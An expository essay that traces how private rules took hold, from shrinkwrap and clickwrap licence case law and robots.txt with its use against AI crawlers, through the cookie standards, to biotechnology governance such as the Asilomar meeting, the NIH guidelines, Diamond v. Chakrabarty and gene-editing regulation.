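Copyright let software companies stop people from copying a program but gave them little control over what buyers did with it. In the 1980s, companies began adding their own rules through *shrinkwrap licences*, printed terms that a buyer supposedly accepted by tearing the plastic film off the box. Nobody negotiated these terms, and for years it was unclear whether courts would enforce them. In the 1990s, web programmers wrote another kind of private rule, technical conventions for crawlers and browsers. These had no legal force, but website owners still use one of them more than thirty years later.

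### ProCD's telephone listings

The leading case on shrinkwrap licences concerned a telephone directory. ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling about 95 million listings from more than 3,000 printed directories. Because the telephone companies would not rent out their computerised listings at a reasonable price, ProCD paid workers in Beijing $3.50 a day to type in every directory twice, as Laboratorium's *A Clickwrap Sonata* recounts. ProCD sold the database on CD-ROM for about $150 to consumers and for more to businesses, and the consumer licence prohibited commercial use.

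Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version in Madison, Wisconsin, in 1994 and ignored the licence. He formed a company that offered the listings online for less than ProCD charged its commercial customers. ProCD sued. The Supreme Court had held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory was not original enough for copyright, so copyright gave the listings themselves little protection, and ProCD needed the licence to be a binding contract.

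The trial judge, Barbara Crabb, ruled that the licence was invalid. The box mentioned a licence, but buyers could not read the terms until they had paid, and Crabb held that nobody can agree to hidden terms. She followed the reasoning of *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), in which a company ordered software by telephone and received it with licence terms on the packaging. A federal appeals court treated those terms as a proposal to change a sale that the two companies had already agreed. Crabb also held that federal copyright law would have overridden even a valid licence.

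The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed Crabb in June 1996. Covotta and Sergeeff (1998), in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, describe this as a break with a trend, because courts after *Step-Saver* had generally refused to enforce shrinkwrap licences. Easterbrook (1996), in the ruling itself, also titled *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, saw no such trend. He counted three earlier cases that touched on the subject, and none involved consumers or directly answered the question.

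Easterbrook agreed that a buyer cannot accept hidden terms. But one term printed on the box was that the software came with a licence, and Zeidenberg had accepted that term by buying it. Printing the whole licence on the outside would have required microscopic type. Easterbrook pointed out that people often pay first and see the details later, as when they buy insurance, an airline ticket or a radio with its warranty inside the carton.

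He found support in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that governs sales in nearly every state. It allows a contract to be made "in any manner sufficient to show agreement", including by conduct. A seller may therefore propose that the buyer accept the terms by using the product after having a chance to read them. ProCD's program displayed the licence on the screen and would not continue until the user indicated acceptance. Zeidenberg kept the discs, although he could have returned them for a refund.

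Easterbrook also thought the licence was good for consumers. If businesses could buy the $150 version, ProCD would have to raise its price for everyone. A consumer who valued the listings at $200 gained $50 by buying them for $150, but would stop buying if the price rose above $200.

Much of this depends on the refund being realistic, and Laboratorium notes that shops hated taking back opened software. Covotta and Sergeeff agreed with Easterbrook about contracts but thought he took for granted that buyers had notice of the terms. They worried that sellers could slip in unreasonable terms, although they expected competition and the courts to discourage this. Other scholars objected to the way Easterbrook set aside *Step-Saver*, which was to say that the part of the Code applied there was irrelevant when only one side had used a standard form.

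### From software to other consumer contracts

Within a year, the same court extended the ruling beyond software in *Hill v. Gateway 2000*, which concerned a computer ordered by telephone. The terms came in the box, and the buyers had 30 days to send the computer back. They argued that the earlier decision covered only software, but the court replied that "ProCD is about the law of contract, not the law of software" (quoted in Kim 2014, *The Wrap Contract Morass*).

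Courts elsewhere followed the same reasoning. The textbook chapter *Consumer and Online Licensing* reprints a Washington State case in which a construction company, Mortenson, used a program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program showed an error message 19 times on the day Mortenson prepared the bid, which came out about $1.95 million lower than the company intended. Mortenson said it had never seen the licence, which limited the software maker's liability to the price of the program. In 2000 the state's highest court enforced the limit anyway, citing *ProCD* and *Hill*.

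Three years later, another federal appeals court enforced a shrinkwrap licence that banned *reverse engineering* (taking a program apart to learn how it works), even though copyright law would probably have allowed the practice. A dissenting judge objected that people can give up such rights in a freely negotiated contract but should not lose them through a form they have to accept. European law was closer to the dissenter's view, since the 1991 software directive voided contract terms that removed the right to decompile a program for compatibility.

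Online sales were an easier case than *ProCD*, because a website can show its terms before anyone pays. Courts soon enforced *clickwrap* agreements, in which the user clicks a button marked "I agree". *Browsewrap* terms, which are placed behind a link and are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, were a harder case.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set the main limit in a case about Netscape, an early browser maker. Netscape's site invited visitors to click a button to download a free program, SmartDownload. The only mention of a licence was below the button, and visitors had to scroll down to see it. When users sued, Netscape argued that the licence required them to go to arbitration.

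Sotomayor (2002), in *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation*, held that clicking a download button does not signify agreement to terms that a reasonable person would not know about. She required "reasonably conspicuous notice" and an unambiguous sign of assent. She distinguished *ProCD* because its customers saw the licence on their screens every time they ran the program. Proskauer's *In Clickwrap Data Pass Contract Dispute, Second Circuit Sacks E-Mail Notice* (2012) reports that the same court later refused to enforce an arbitration clause that a company had emailed to customers after they enrolled in a loyalty scheme.

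These limits concern how a company presents its terms, so it can satisfy them by moving a notice or adding a button. Writing another clause costs the company almost nothing, while customers gain little from reading terms they cannot negotiate. The textbook notes that even Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted he does not read them. Legislatures did little to change this. Only two states, Virginia and Maryland, passed a model statute confirming that terms shown after payment are valid, so judges continued to decide the rule.

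### Measuring the influence of *ProCD*

Only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit's three states had to follow *ProCD*. State courts there could disagree, because contract law is mainly state law. Three law professors, Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, tried to measure how far the ruling spread. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, had asked them in 2012 to draft a *Restatement* of consumer contract law. A Restatement summarises the rules judges have made. It binds nobody, but courts often cite it.

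The professors gathered every decision they could find, published or unpublished, on terms that a customer sees only after buying. They found 67 from 1954 to 2015, only six of which concerned software. They recorded the outcome of each and counted how often courts in other states and federal circuits had cited it. Those citations are informative because the later judges were free to ignore the decisions.

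Before *ProCD*, courts accepted such terms in five of ten cases. Afterwards they accepted them in 50 of 57, and the last rejection in the sample came in 2005. By August 2014, out-of-state courts had cited *ProCD* 169 times, about nine times a year. *Hill* came second with 92 citations, while *Klocek v. Gateway*, a Kansas trial-court ruling from 2000 that rejected *ProCD*, had 27. Law students had learned *ProCD* and *Klocek* side by side, as if the courts were split between them.

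This is some of the best quantitative evidence for the increasing returns Hathaway described, in which one judge's reasoning saves the next judge work. Nearly all the later decisions that accepted such terms cited *ProCD*, and few relied on the section of the Code that Easterbrook had applied. But the figures don't prove that the ruling caused the trend. Ten earlier cases, many with different facts, are a weak baseline, and judges may have cited *ProCD* for an answer they would have reached anyway as more people bought goods by telephone and online. The most senior courts also agreed less. Of the 15 state high courts and federal appeals courts that had ruled on the question, 11 had accepted the terms in their most recent ruling.

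The draft Restatement also drew on five other studies of this kind, and critics rechecked three of them. Klass, in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*, re-examined 51 decisions on whether a company's privacy policy can be part of its contract with a customer. The drafters had reported that courts said yes seven times as often as no, in 35 cases against 5. Klass found that only 15 of the decisions addressed the question, and that in those, courts said yes less than three times as often as no.

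Another team reread 186 decisions on clickwrap and on changes to existing contracts without knowing how the drafters had classified them. In *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, they judged nearly half of the clickwrap cases and nearly two-thirds of those on contract changes irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant cases were disputes between businesses, and higher courts had reversed others. According to Legal Newsline's *This doesn't help*, the team also complained that the drafters had relied on only 20 state-court decisions, from 13 states, although state courts have the last word on state contract law.

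In reply, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler pointed out in *Reporters' Statement Concerning Research Methods* that the critics' own figures favoured the draft rules. Courts had treated privacy policies as contracts in 11 of Klass's 15 cases and enforced clickwrap terms in 89% of the cases that the other team considered relevant. The reporters called the counts a secondary "safety check" on ordinary legal research. Credit Slips' *ALI Consumer Contracts Restatement* (2019) disputes that description because the early drafts mentioned no other method.

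The recodings don't change the direction of the results, but they make the sample much smaller and the majorities less impressive. Neither team rechecked the 67 decisions behind the *ProCD* figures, but one of Klass's criticisms probably applies to them too. He found that most decisions citing the supposed leading privacy case did not cite it for the relevant point. *ProCD* also contains a well-known ruling on copyright, so some of its 169 citations may not concern terms in a box.

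The institute's members approved the Restatement in May 2022, after changes to the 2019 draft, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ALI Members Approve Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* (2022). The American Law Institute announced the official text two years later in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts Is Available* (2024). The drafters' proposed rule for terms shown after purchase had the same two conditions as *ProCD*, notice beforehand and a chance to back out. A judge who wants to enforce such terms can now cite the Restatement as well as the cases it summarises.

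### When copyright law overrides the terms

The other half of *ProCD* has had a more mixed reception. The Copyright Act overrides, or *preempts*, state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright. Crabb thought ProCD's licence created such a right, since it stopped people from copying facts that Congress had left free. Easterbrook disagreed because a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone.

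Rub's *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google* reports more than 300 federal opinions on this question. Most follow Easterbrook, but the appeals courts in Cincinnati and New York look at what the contract forbids. The New York court's main decision concerned Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius planted tiny mistakes in some lyrics, and the mistakes turned up in Google's search results. Genius could not sue for copyright infringement because the songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service, which prohibited commercial copying.

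In *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode Genius's contract claim because a promise not to copy adds nothing to what copyright already covers. The decision was a summary order, which does not set a precedent, but it left website owners in New York with a weaker case than those in Chicago. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal.

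A trial court in California reached a similar result by another route in 2024. X, formerly Twitter, had sued Bright Data, which scrapes public posts (collects them automatically) and sells them. The judge asked whether X's terms conflicted with the purposes of copyright law, even if they were not equivalent to copyright. X's users own their posts, and many are happy to have them copied. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) quotes the judge's concern that X would entrench "its own private copyright system". A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, welcomes this approach as broader than the usual test.

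AI companies now raise the same defence. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for allegedly scraping users' posts to train them. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that Reddit brought no copyright claim and relied on breach of contract and other state-law claims. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law overrode all of these claims. A federal judge disagreed on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*.

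Anthropic then repeated the argument in state court. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported in August that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point that its terms also protect users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. Websites also try to keep automated visitors out on grounds other than contract. Amazon relied on computer-access laws against Perplexity's shopping assistant in an appeal decided the same month, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

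### How robots.txt became standard

Website owners already had a much simpler way to refuse crawlers before any of these lawsuits. A *crawler*, or robot, is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search index. Early crawlers sometimes requested pages so quickly that they overwhelmed small servers. In 1994 Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early web directory, proposed that site owners publish their wishes in a text file called robots.txt.

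The format is simple enough to write by hand. The line `User-agent: *` applies to every crawler, and `Disallow: /drafts/` below it is a request to stay out of the "drafts" folder. A site can also give a named crawler separate instructions. A cooperative crawler downloads the file before fetching anything else and looks for the lines that apply to it. Nothing in the file stops a crawler that ignores it, and Koster's 1994 document stated that the convention was "not enforced by anybody".

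Robots.txt lasted because it benefited both sides and took little effort to follow. Site owners wanted search engines to find most of their pages, and search companies wanted sites to tolerate their crawlers. A search company could honour the file with a few lines of code, and ignoring it would have given sites a reason to block the company altogether. Once the main search engines read robots.txt, site owners had little reason to use any other format, and new crawler operators had little reason to invent one.

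Programmers still interpreted unusual robots.txt files differently. Koster and three Google engineers wrote a formal specification, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main internet standards body, published as RFC 9309 in September 2022, making robots.txt an official standard after 28 years. Among other things, it required crawlers to read at least 500 kibibytes of a long file and to assume that a site forbids crawling if a server error makes the file unavailable. It also stated that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and compliance remained voluntary.

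### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Within a year of RFC 9309, site owners were using robots.txt to refuse AI training, a purpose Koster had not had in mind. In August 2023 OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that sites could refuse it. Google soon offered a separate label that let sites refuse AI training while staying in its search index. The old exchange of access for readers worked less well here, because a company that trains a model on an article may never send readers to its publisher.

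*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, audited 14,000 web domains that supply text for AI training. In about a year, sites used robots.txt to close off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, so many sites prohibited in their legal terms what their robots.txt files still allowed. Crawlers would struggle to interpret those terms, although they can read robots.txt.

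Compliance with robots.txt depends on the crawler and on how strict the instructions are. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the files on their own institution's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers, which fetch pages to answer users' questions, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access, reported that the share of AI scraping that bypassed robots.txt on its clients' sites rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 12.9% in early 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' concern about scraping, but the experiment also found bots ignoring robots.txt. Both counts miss some crawlers that disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, so the true rate of evasion is probably higher.

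American courts have given the robots.txt file little force of its own. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of a suit by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. Ziff Davis had argued that crawling a site against its robots.txt file broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The judge disagreed, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes the decision as the first on this point in AI copyright litigation.

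The ruling covers one statute and binds no other court. Robots.txt began as a request, but it has acquired some indirect legal force in other ways. A site owner can still use the file as evidence that a crawler's operator knew it was unwelcome, which may support another legal claim, such as the trespass claim that succeeded in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* in 2000. Europe has gone further, with a 2019 directive that generally lets companies mine online works for data unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable way. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to follow robots.txt. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

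Robots.txt is also a clumsy way to state preferences about AI. A site can use it to tell a named crawler which pages to avoid, but not to say what the crawler's operator may do with the pages it collects. A site that objects to AI training has to list each company's crawler and update the list whenever a new one appears. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to define a common vocabulary, so that a site could, for instance, accept search indexing but refuse model training. Sites would attach these preferences to robots.txt or to the information a server sends with each page.

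The group aimed to finish in August 2025 but missed the date. Its members had trouble agreeing on categories, partly because search engines now use AI to write answers, which makes it hard to separate search from AI. Building the new preferences on robots.txt makes adoption easier, since sites and crawlers already use the file, but compliance would still be voluntary, as it is with robots.txt now.

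### Cookies and the standard that browsers ignored

The users who sued Netscape over SmartDownload alleged that the program secretly reported the files they downloaded, along with an identifying *cookie*. A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and receives back on later visits. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 so that sites could keep track of things such as the contents of a shopping basket.

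Advertisers soon found another use for cookies. When a news page displays an advertisement from another company's server, that server can set its own cookie, called a *third-party cookie*. If the company also places advertisements on a travel site and a health site, it can recognise the same browser on all three and build a record of the interests of a person who may never have heard of the company.

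The IETF tried to prevent this in February 1997 with RFC 2109, written by David Kristol of Bell Labs and Lou Montulli, the Netscape engineer who had invented cookies. It required browsers to reject third-party cookies unless the user chose to allow them. The two leading browsers, from Netscape and Microsoft, already accepted them by default, and neither company changed its setting. Advertising companies, which had begun to build their businesses on that default, lobbied against the rule.

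The IETF kept a similar rule in a revised standard in 2000, with no more success. In 2011 it changed the standard to match practice by issuing RFC 6265, which described how browsers actually handled cookies and let browser makers decide how to treat third-party cookies.

RFC 2109 and robots.txt both relied on voluntary compliance, but complying with RFC 2109 was riskier. A search engine that honoured robots.txt gave up a few pages and kept the goodwill of site owners, whereas a browser maker that honoured RFC 2109 risked breaking websites and angering advertisers, while rivals that ignored the standard lost nothing. Users might have welcomed the change, but few knew the setting existed. European law later required sites to get consent for most tracking cookies, which led to the familiar consent banners but didn't change what browsers accepted.

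Browser makers could still change the default. Apple's Safari restricted third-party cookies from its launch in 2003 and blocked them completely in 2020. Mozilla's Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019. Unlike Apple and Mozilla, Google ran a large advertising network across other people's websites, and its Chrome browser had most of the market. In January 2020, Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years.

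Many other companies relied on third-party cookies by the time Google planned to block them in Chrome. Rival advertising firms complained that the change would strengthen Google, which could still collect data from its own services, and the British competition authority opened an investigation. Google postponed the change several times. In April 2025, 28 years after RFC 2109, it decided to keep Chrome's existing setting.

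## Biotechnology: temporary limits and first classifications that lasted

The biologists who asked their colleagues in 1974 to stop some genetic experiments had no legal authority to make them stop, just as the IETF could not make browser companies follow its cookie standard. But two years later, the main American funder of their work made a version of their advice a condition of its grants. Biotechnology also led to a landmark patent ruling about a bacterium that never went on sale, two opposite approaches to genetically modified crops, and a limit on embryo research that no laboratory could reach when Parliament adopted it.

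### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and put the result, called *recombinant DNA*, into bacteria. In the spring of 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and a few colleagues met at MIT to discuss the possible dangers, such as a harmless microbe acquiring a gene that causes cancer or a dangerous one becoming resistant to antibiotics. The work needed only benchtop equipment, so scientists could do it in ordinary university buildings in the middle of cities. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before*, the group published a letter in three journals asking scientists to pause certain experiments voluntarily.

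In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended temporarily extending the pause and proposed a scheme that matched each type of experiment to suitable precautions. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

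The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research at universities, drew heavily on this scheme in the guidelines it issued in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to facilities built for the deadliest germs, and banned a few kinds of experiment. NIH needed no new law because it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants, but this meant they did not bind companies that paid for their own research. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

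Some cities filled part of that gap. On the evening that officials announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. The city set up a review board, which met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned researchers about their plans. The council threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines by adding a five-person biohazards committee and regular inspections.

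Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that admirers of Asilomar overlook this wider process, and they credit the ordinance with building the public trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away, but how much it helped is hard to measure, because Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

The original precautions did not last long. At a workshop in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, and the experiments caused no known outbreak. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest level of containment. NIH could make these changes itself. If Congress had written the 1976 precautions into law, scientists might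 have had to persuade it to amend the law each time the evidence improved.

The system of oversight lasted much longer than the precautions. Under the 1978 revision, an institution that accepted NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the guidelines to all its research of that kind, whoever funded it. It also needed a local biosafety committee with some members from outside the institution. These committees still review such research. In the 1980s NIH's national advisory committee also began to review proposals for human gene therapy. NIH ended these reviews in 2019 because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviewed the same trials.

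Asilomar was not the only source of this model. In 1974, after revelations about the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed the National Research Act. It required local boards to review federally funded research on human subjects, and each board had to include at least one person to represent nonscientific concerns. NIH therefore had a similar system to copy when it wrote its own rules, and might have relied on local committees even without the Asilomar meeting.

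Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. The 1976 rules' failure to cover private companies would matter more for AI, because private companies fund most of the development of advanced AI and a government funder has little money to withhold from them.

### A patent on a living bacterium

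While NIH was relaxing its guidelines, a dispute over patenting a microbe was moving through the courts. In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, applied for a patent on a bacterium that could break down several components of crude oil. Earlier proposals for treating oil spills had used mixtures of strains, each digesting a different component, but not all the strains survived. Chakrabarty put several of these abilities into one bacterium by transferring *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. He did not use the recombinant DNA methods that had worried Berg.

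The patent examiner accepted Chakrabarty's claims to the method of making the bacterium, and to the bacterium combined with a floating material such as straw. But the examiner rejected the claims to the bacterium itself, on the grounds that microbes are products of nature and that nobody can patent a living thing. The difference mattered because bacteria reproduce. A patent on the method would stop a rival from repeating the procedure, but a rival who obtained a sample might be able to grow more without using it.

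The Patent Office's appeal board agreed that living things were not patentable. A specialist patent court disagreed, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Court ruled five to four for Chakrabarty. The patent statute covers "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter", and Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress had chosen broad words deliberately. He thought the statute distinguished products of nature from human inventions, whether or not they were alive. In 1948 the Court had refused a patent on a mixture of natural bacteria because each kind behaved as it always had. Chakrabarty's bacterium, by contrast, had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature".

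Justice William Brennan, writing for the dissenters, argued that Congress would have had no reason to pass statutes giving plant breeders special rights, in 1930 and 1970, if ordinary patents already covered living things. He also noted that the 1970 statute excluded bacteria by name. Burger answered that the 1930 act had solved other problems, such as the difficulty of describing a new plant precisely in writing. He suggested that Congress might have excluded bacteria because it agreed with an earlier ruling that they were not plants. Brennan's reading of the two statutes was at least as natural as Burger's, and one more vote would have made it the law until Congress acted.

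General Electric never sold the bacterium for cleaning up oil. The ruling mattered to other companies, including the young biotechnology firm Genentech, which had filed a brief supporting Chakrabarty. Four months after the decision, Genentech first sold shares to the public, and the price rose from $35 to as much as $88 that day. The decision can explain only part of that rise. Genentech had already made human insulin in bacteria, and inventors could patent methods of genetic engineering whichever way the Court ruled. In December 1980, Congress also made it easier for universities to own and license inventions from federally funded research.

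Burger's reasoning covered far more than microbes. The Patent Office's appeal board applied it to plants in 1985, and in 1987 the Office announced that it would consider patents on animals. The next year it granted one on a mouse that Harvard researchers had engineered to develop cancer. In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed by six votes to two that ordinary patents could cover plants. Congress did not set a limit by statute until 2011, when it barred only patents on human organisms.

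In 2002 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a patent on the Harvard mouse by five votes to four, under a statute worded very similarly to the American one. Two years later, again by five votes to four, it held that a farmer had infringed Monsanto's patent on a gene and the cells containing it by growing plants that contained them. Canadian companies therefore obtained much of the same protection for crops without being able to patent a whole plant. The US Supreme Court's 1980 vote clearly affected what Americans could patent, but the Canadian cases suggest that a different vote might have harmed the industry less than its lawyers feared.

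Later limits on patents came from the distinction Burger had drawn. *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) concerned a patent on adjusting the dose of a drug according to the levels of certain by-products in a patient's blood. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the link between those levels and the right dose was a law of nature, and that telling doctors to measure the levels and consider the link added only routine steps. Breyer, who had doubted the need for software copyright, wrote the opinion.

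A year later, in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, the Court considered patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two human genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad had located the genes, and its patents let it stop other laboratories from offering tests. The justices unanimously rejected its argument that separating the DNA from the rest of the chromosome had created something new. But they accepted patents on *complementary DNA*, a laboratory-made version that leaves out the stretches a cell does not use to make a protein.

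By then the Patent Office had been granting patents on genes for about thirty years, and companies had invested in reliance on them. The Court said that such reliance, if it mattered at all, was a concern for Congress. Reliance had helped broadcasters keep their licences, but they were defending them in Congress, which responds to organised industries, while Myriad was defending its patents in a court that was interpreting a statute. Neither case overturned *Chakrabarty*, and engineered microbes, plants and animals remain patentable in the United States.

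### Regulating the product or the process

NIH had written its guidelines for laboratories, but by the early 1980s scientists wanted to take modified organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect potato plants from frost. A federal judge blocked it the next year because NIH had not properly assessed how the test would affect the environment. Companies planning similar releases did not need NIH's approval.

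In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which used existing laws and divided the work among existing agencies according to what a product was for. The FDA would regulate food and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture plants. The principle was that regulators should look at a product's characteristics and use, and that genetic engineering did not by itself make a product dangerous.

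The department's old laws did not fit engineered crops well. It had power over plant pests, so under its 1987 rules an engineered plant needed permission if it contained DNA from a listed pest or if its makers had used a listed pest to insert the DNA. That covered most early engineered crops, because scientists usually inserted genes with *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that causes tumours in plants. Developers could avoid the rules by firing the same gene into the plant's cells on tiny metal particles and using no pest DNA. The American system officially regulated products, but its treatment of crops depended partly on the technique used to make them.

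The European Community openly based its rules on the technique. Its 1990 directive required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone could release a *genetically modified organism* (GMO), which it defined as any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The directive exempted *mutagenesis*, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful mutations. Breeders had done this for decades without much controversy. A new directive in 2001 kept both the definition and the exemption.

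Gene editing posed an unexpected challenge to both systems. CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, dates from 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut can disable a gene without adding anything from another species. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture decided that its rules did not cover a mushroom edited to brown more slowly, because the mushroom contained no pest DNA. Officials were applying a test from 1987, which did not mention gene editing or require them to judge whether it was safe.

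In Europe, the question was whether edited plants fell under the old exemption for mutagenesis. A French farming union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other associations challenged French legislation that exempted all organisms obtained by mutagenesis, according to SCC Online's *ECJ*. The adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought such organisms were generally exempt, but the Court disagreed. Agence Europe's *ECJ says EU rules apply to new GMOs* reports that in July 2018 the Court limited the exemption to techniques that people had traditionally used and that had long proved safe. It was concerned that newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes.

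Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, was growing a gene-edited cabbage at the time. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes his reaction: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Many biologists thought the result absurd, because radiation scatters mutations at random through a plant's DNA, while editing usually makes far fewer changes. The Court's position was legally reasonable, since the directive's preamble justified the exemption by a long record of safe use, which gene editing did not have in 2018. But the ruling was hard to enforce. A laboratory can often find a small edit if it knows where to look, but may be unable to show that the mutation did not arise naturally.

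Changing the rule took most of a decade. EU governments asked for a study in 2019, and the European Commission proposed new rules in 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the GMO rules until then.

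The regulation covers plants changed by targeted mutagenesis or by adding genes from the same species or one it can breed with. European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories:

- **Category 1** is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the plants escape most GMO requirements, though suppliers must label the seed.
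- **Category 2** is for plants with more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and member states may ban farmers from growing them.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Regulation still depends partly on the technique used, although Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the change as a shift towards judging a plant by its final genetic make-up. A breeder who obtains a mutation by editing needs category 1 status, while one who obtains the identical mutation with radiation does not. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the reform offers no comparable route for farm animals or microorganisms.

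England changed its rules sooner than the EU did. After Britain left the EU, the UK Parliament could replace the inherited rules for England alone, and in 2023 it passed an act that removed "precision bred" plants and animals from the GMO regime. The EU needed agreement between the European Parliament and a majority of its governments, several of which opposed the reform. The old rule therefore lasted longer in the EU partly because more people had to agree to replace it.

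The American rules have been just as hard to replace. The Department of Agriculture's plant-health agency, APHIS, announced in 2004 that it would revise them. It published a first proposal in 2008 and a final rule in May 2020, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). The 2020 rule moved closer to the 1986 principle. It exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. For other plants, APHIS would assess whether the new trait itself was likely to create a pest risk.

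Farming and environmental groups sued in 2021, arguing that the agency had in effect abandoned its oversight. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down. Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reports that he found the agency had acted "arbitrarily and capriciously", the usual legal ground for setting aside a rule that an agency has not properly justified. He left earlier decisions under the rule in place (APHIS, 2024). Later that month the agency announced that it would return to its pre-2020 framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024).

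Twenty years after APHIS set out to replace the 1987 approach, it was using that approach again. The groups that brought the case may have gained less oversight than they hoped for, because under the 1987 approach a plant made without any pest DNA can fall outside the agency's review, whatever its new trait is.

The first choice of framework explains only part of the difference between the two continents. European shoppers were more hostile to modified food, particularly after the mad cow disease crisis of 1996, and a product-based law would not have made them buy it. The choice had a clearer effect on gene editing, which nobody had in mind in 1986 or 1990. Officials and judges in each system had to decide whether it fitted a definition written for other methods.

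### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF left some embryos unused, and governments had to decide what scientists could do with them. In 1979 an ethics board advising the US health department concluded that research could be acceptable, on certain conditions, up to 14 days after fertilisation, by which time an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb. The government never acted on that advice. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law sets a time limit for research funded by others.

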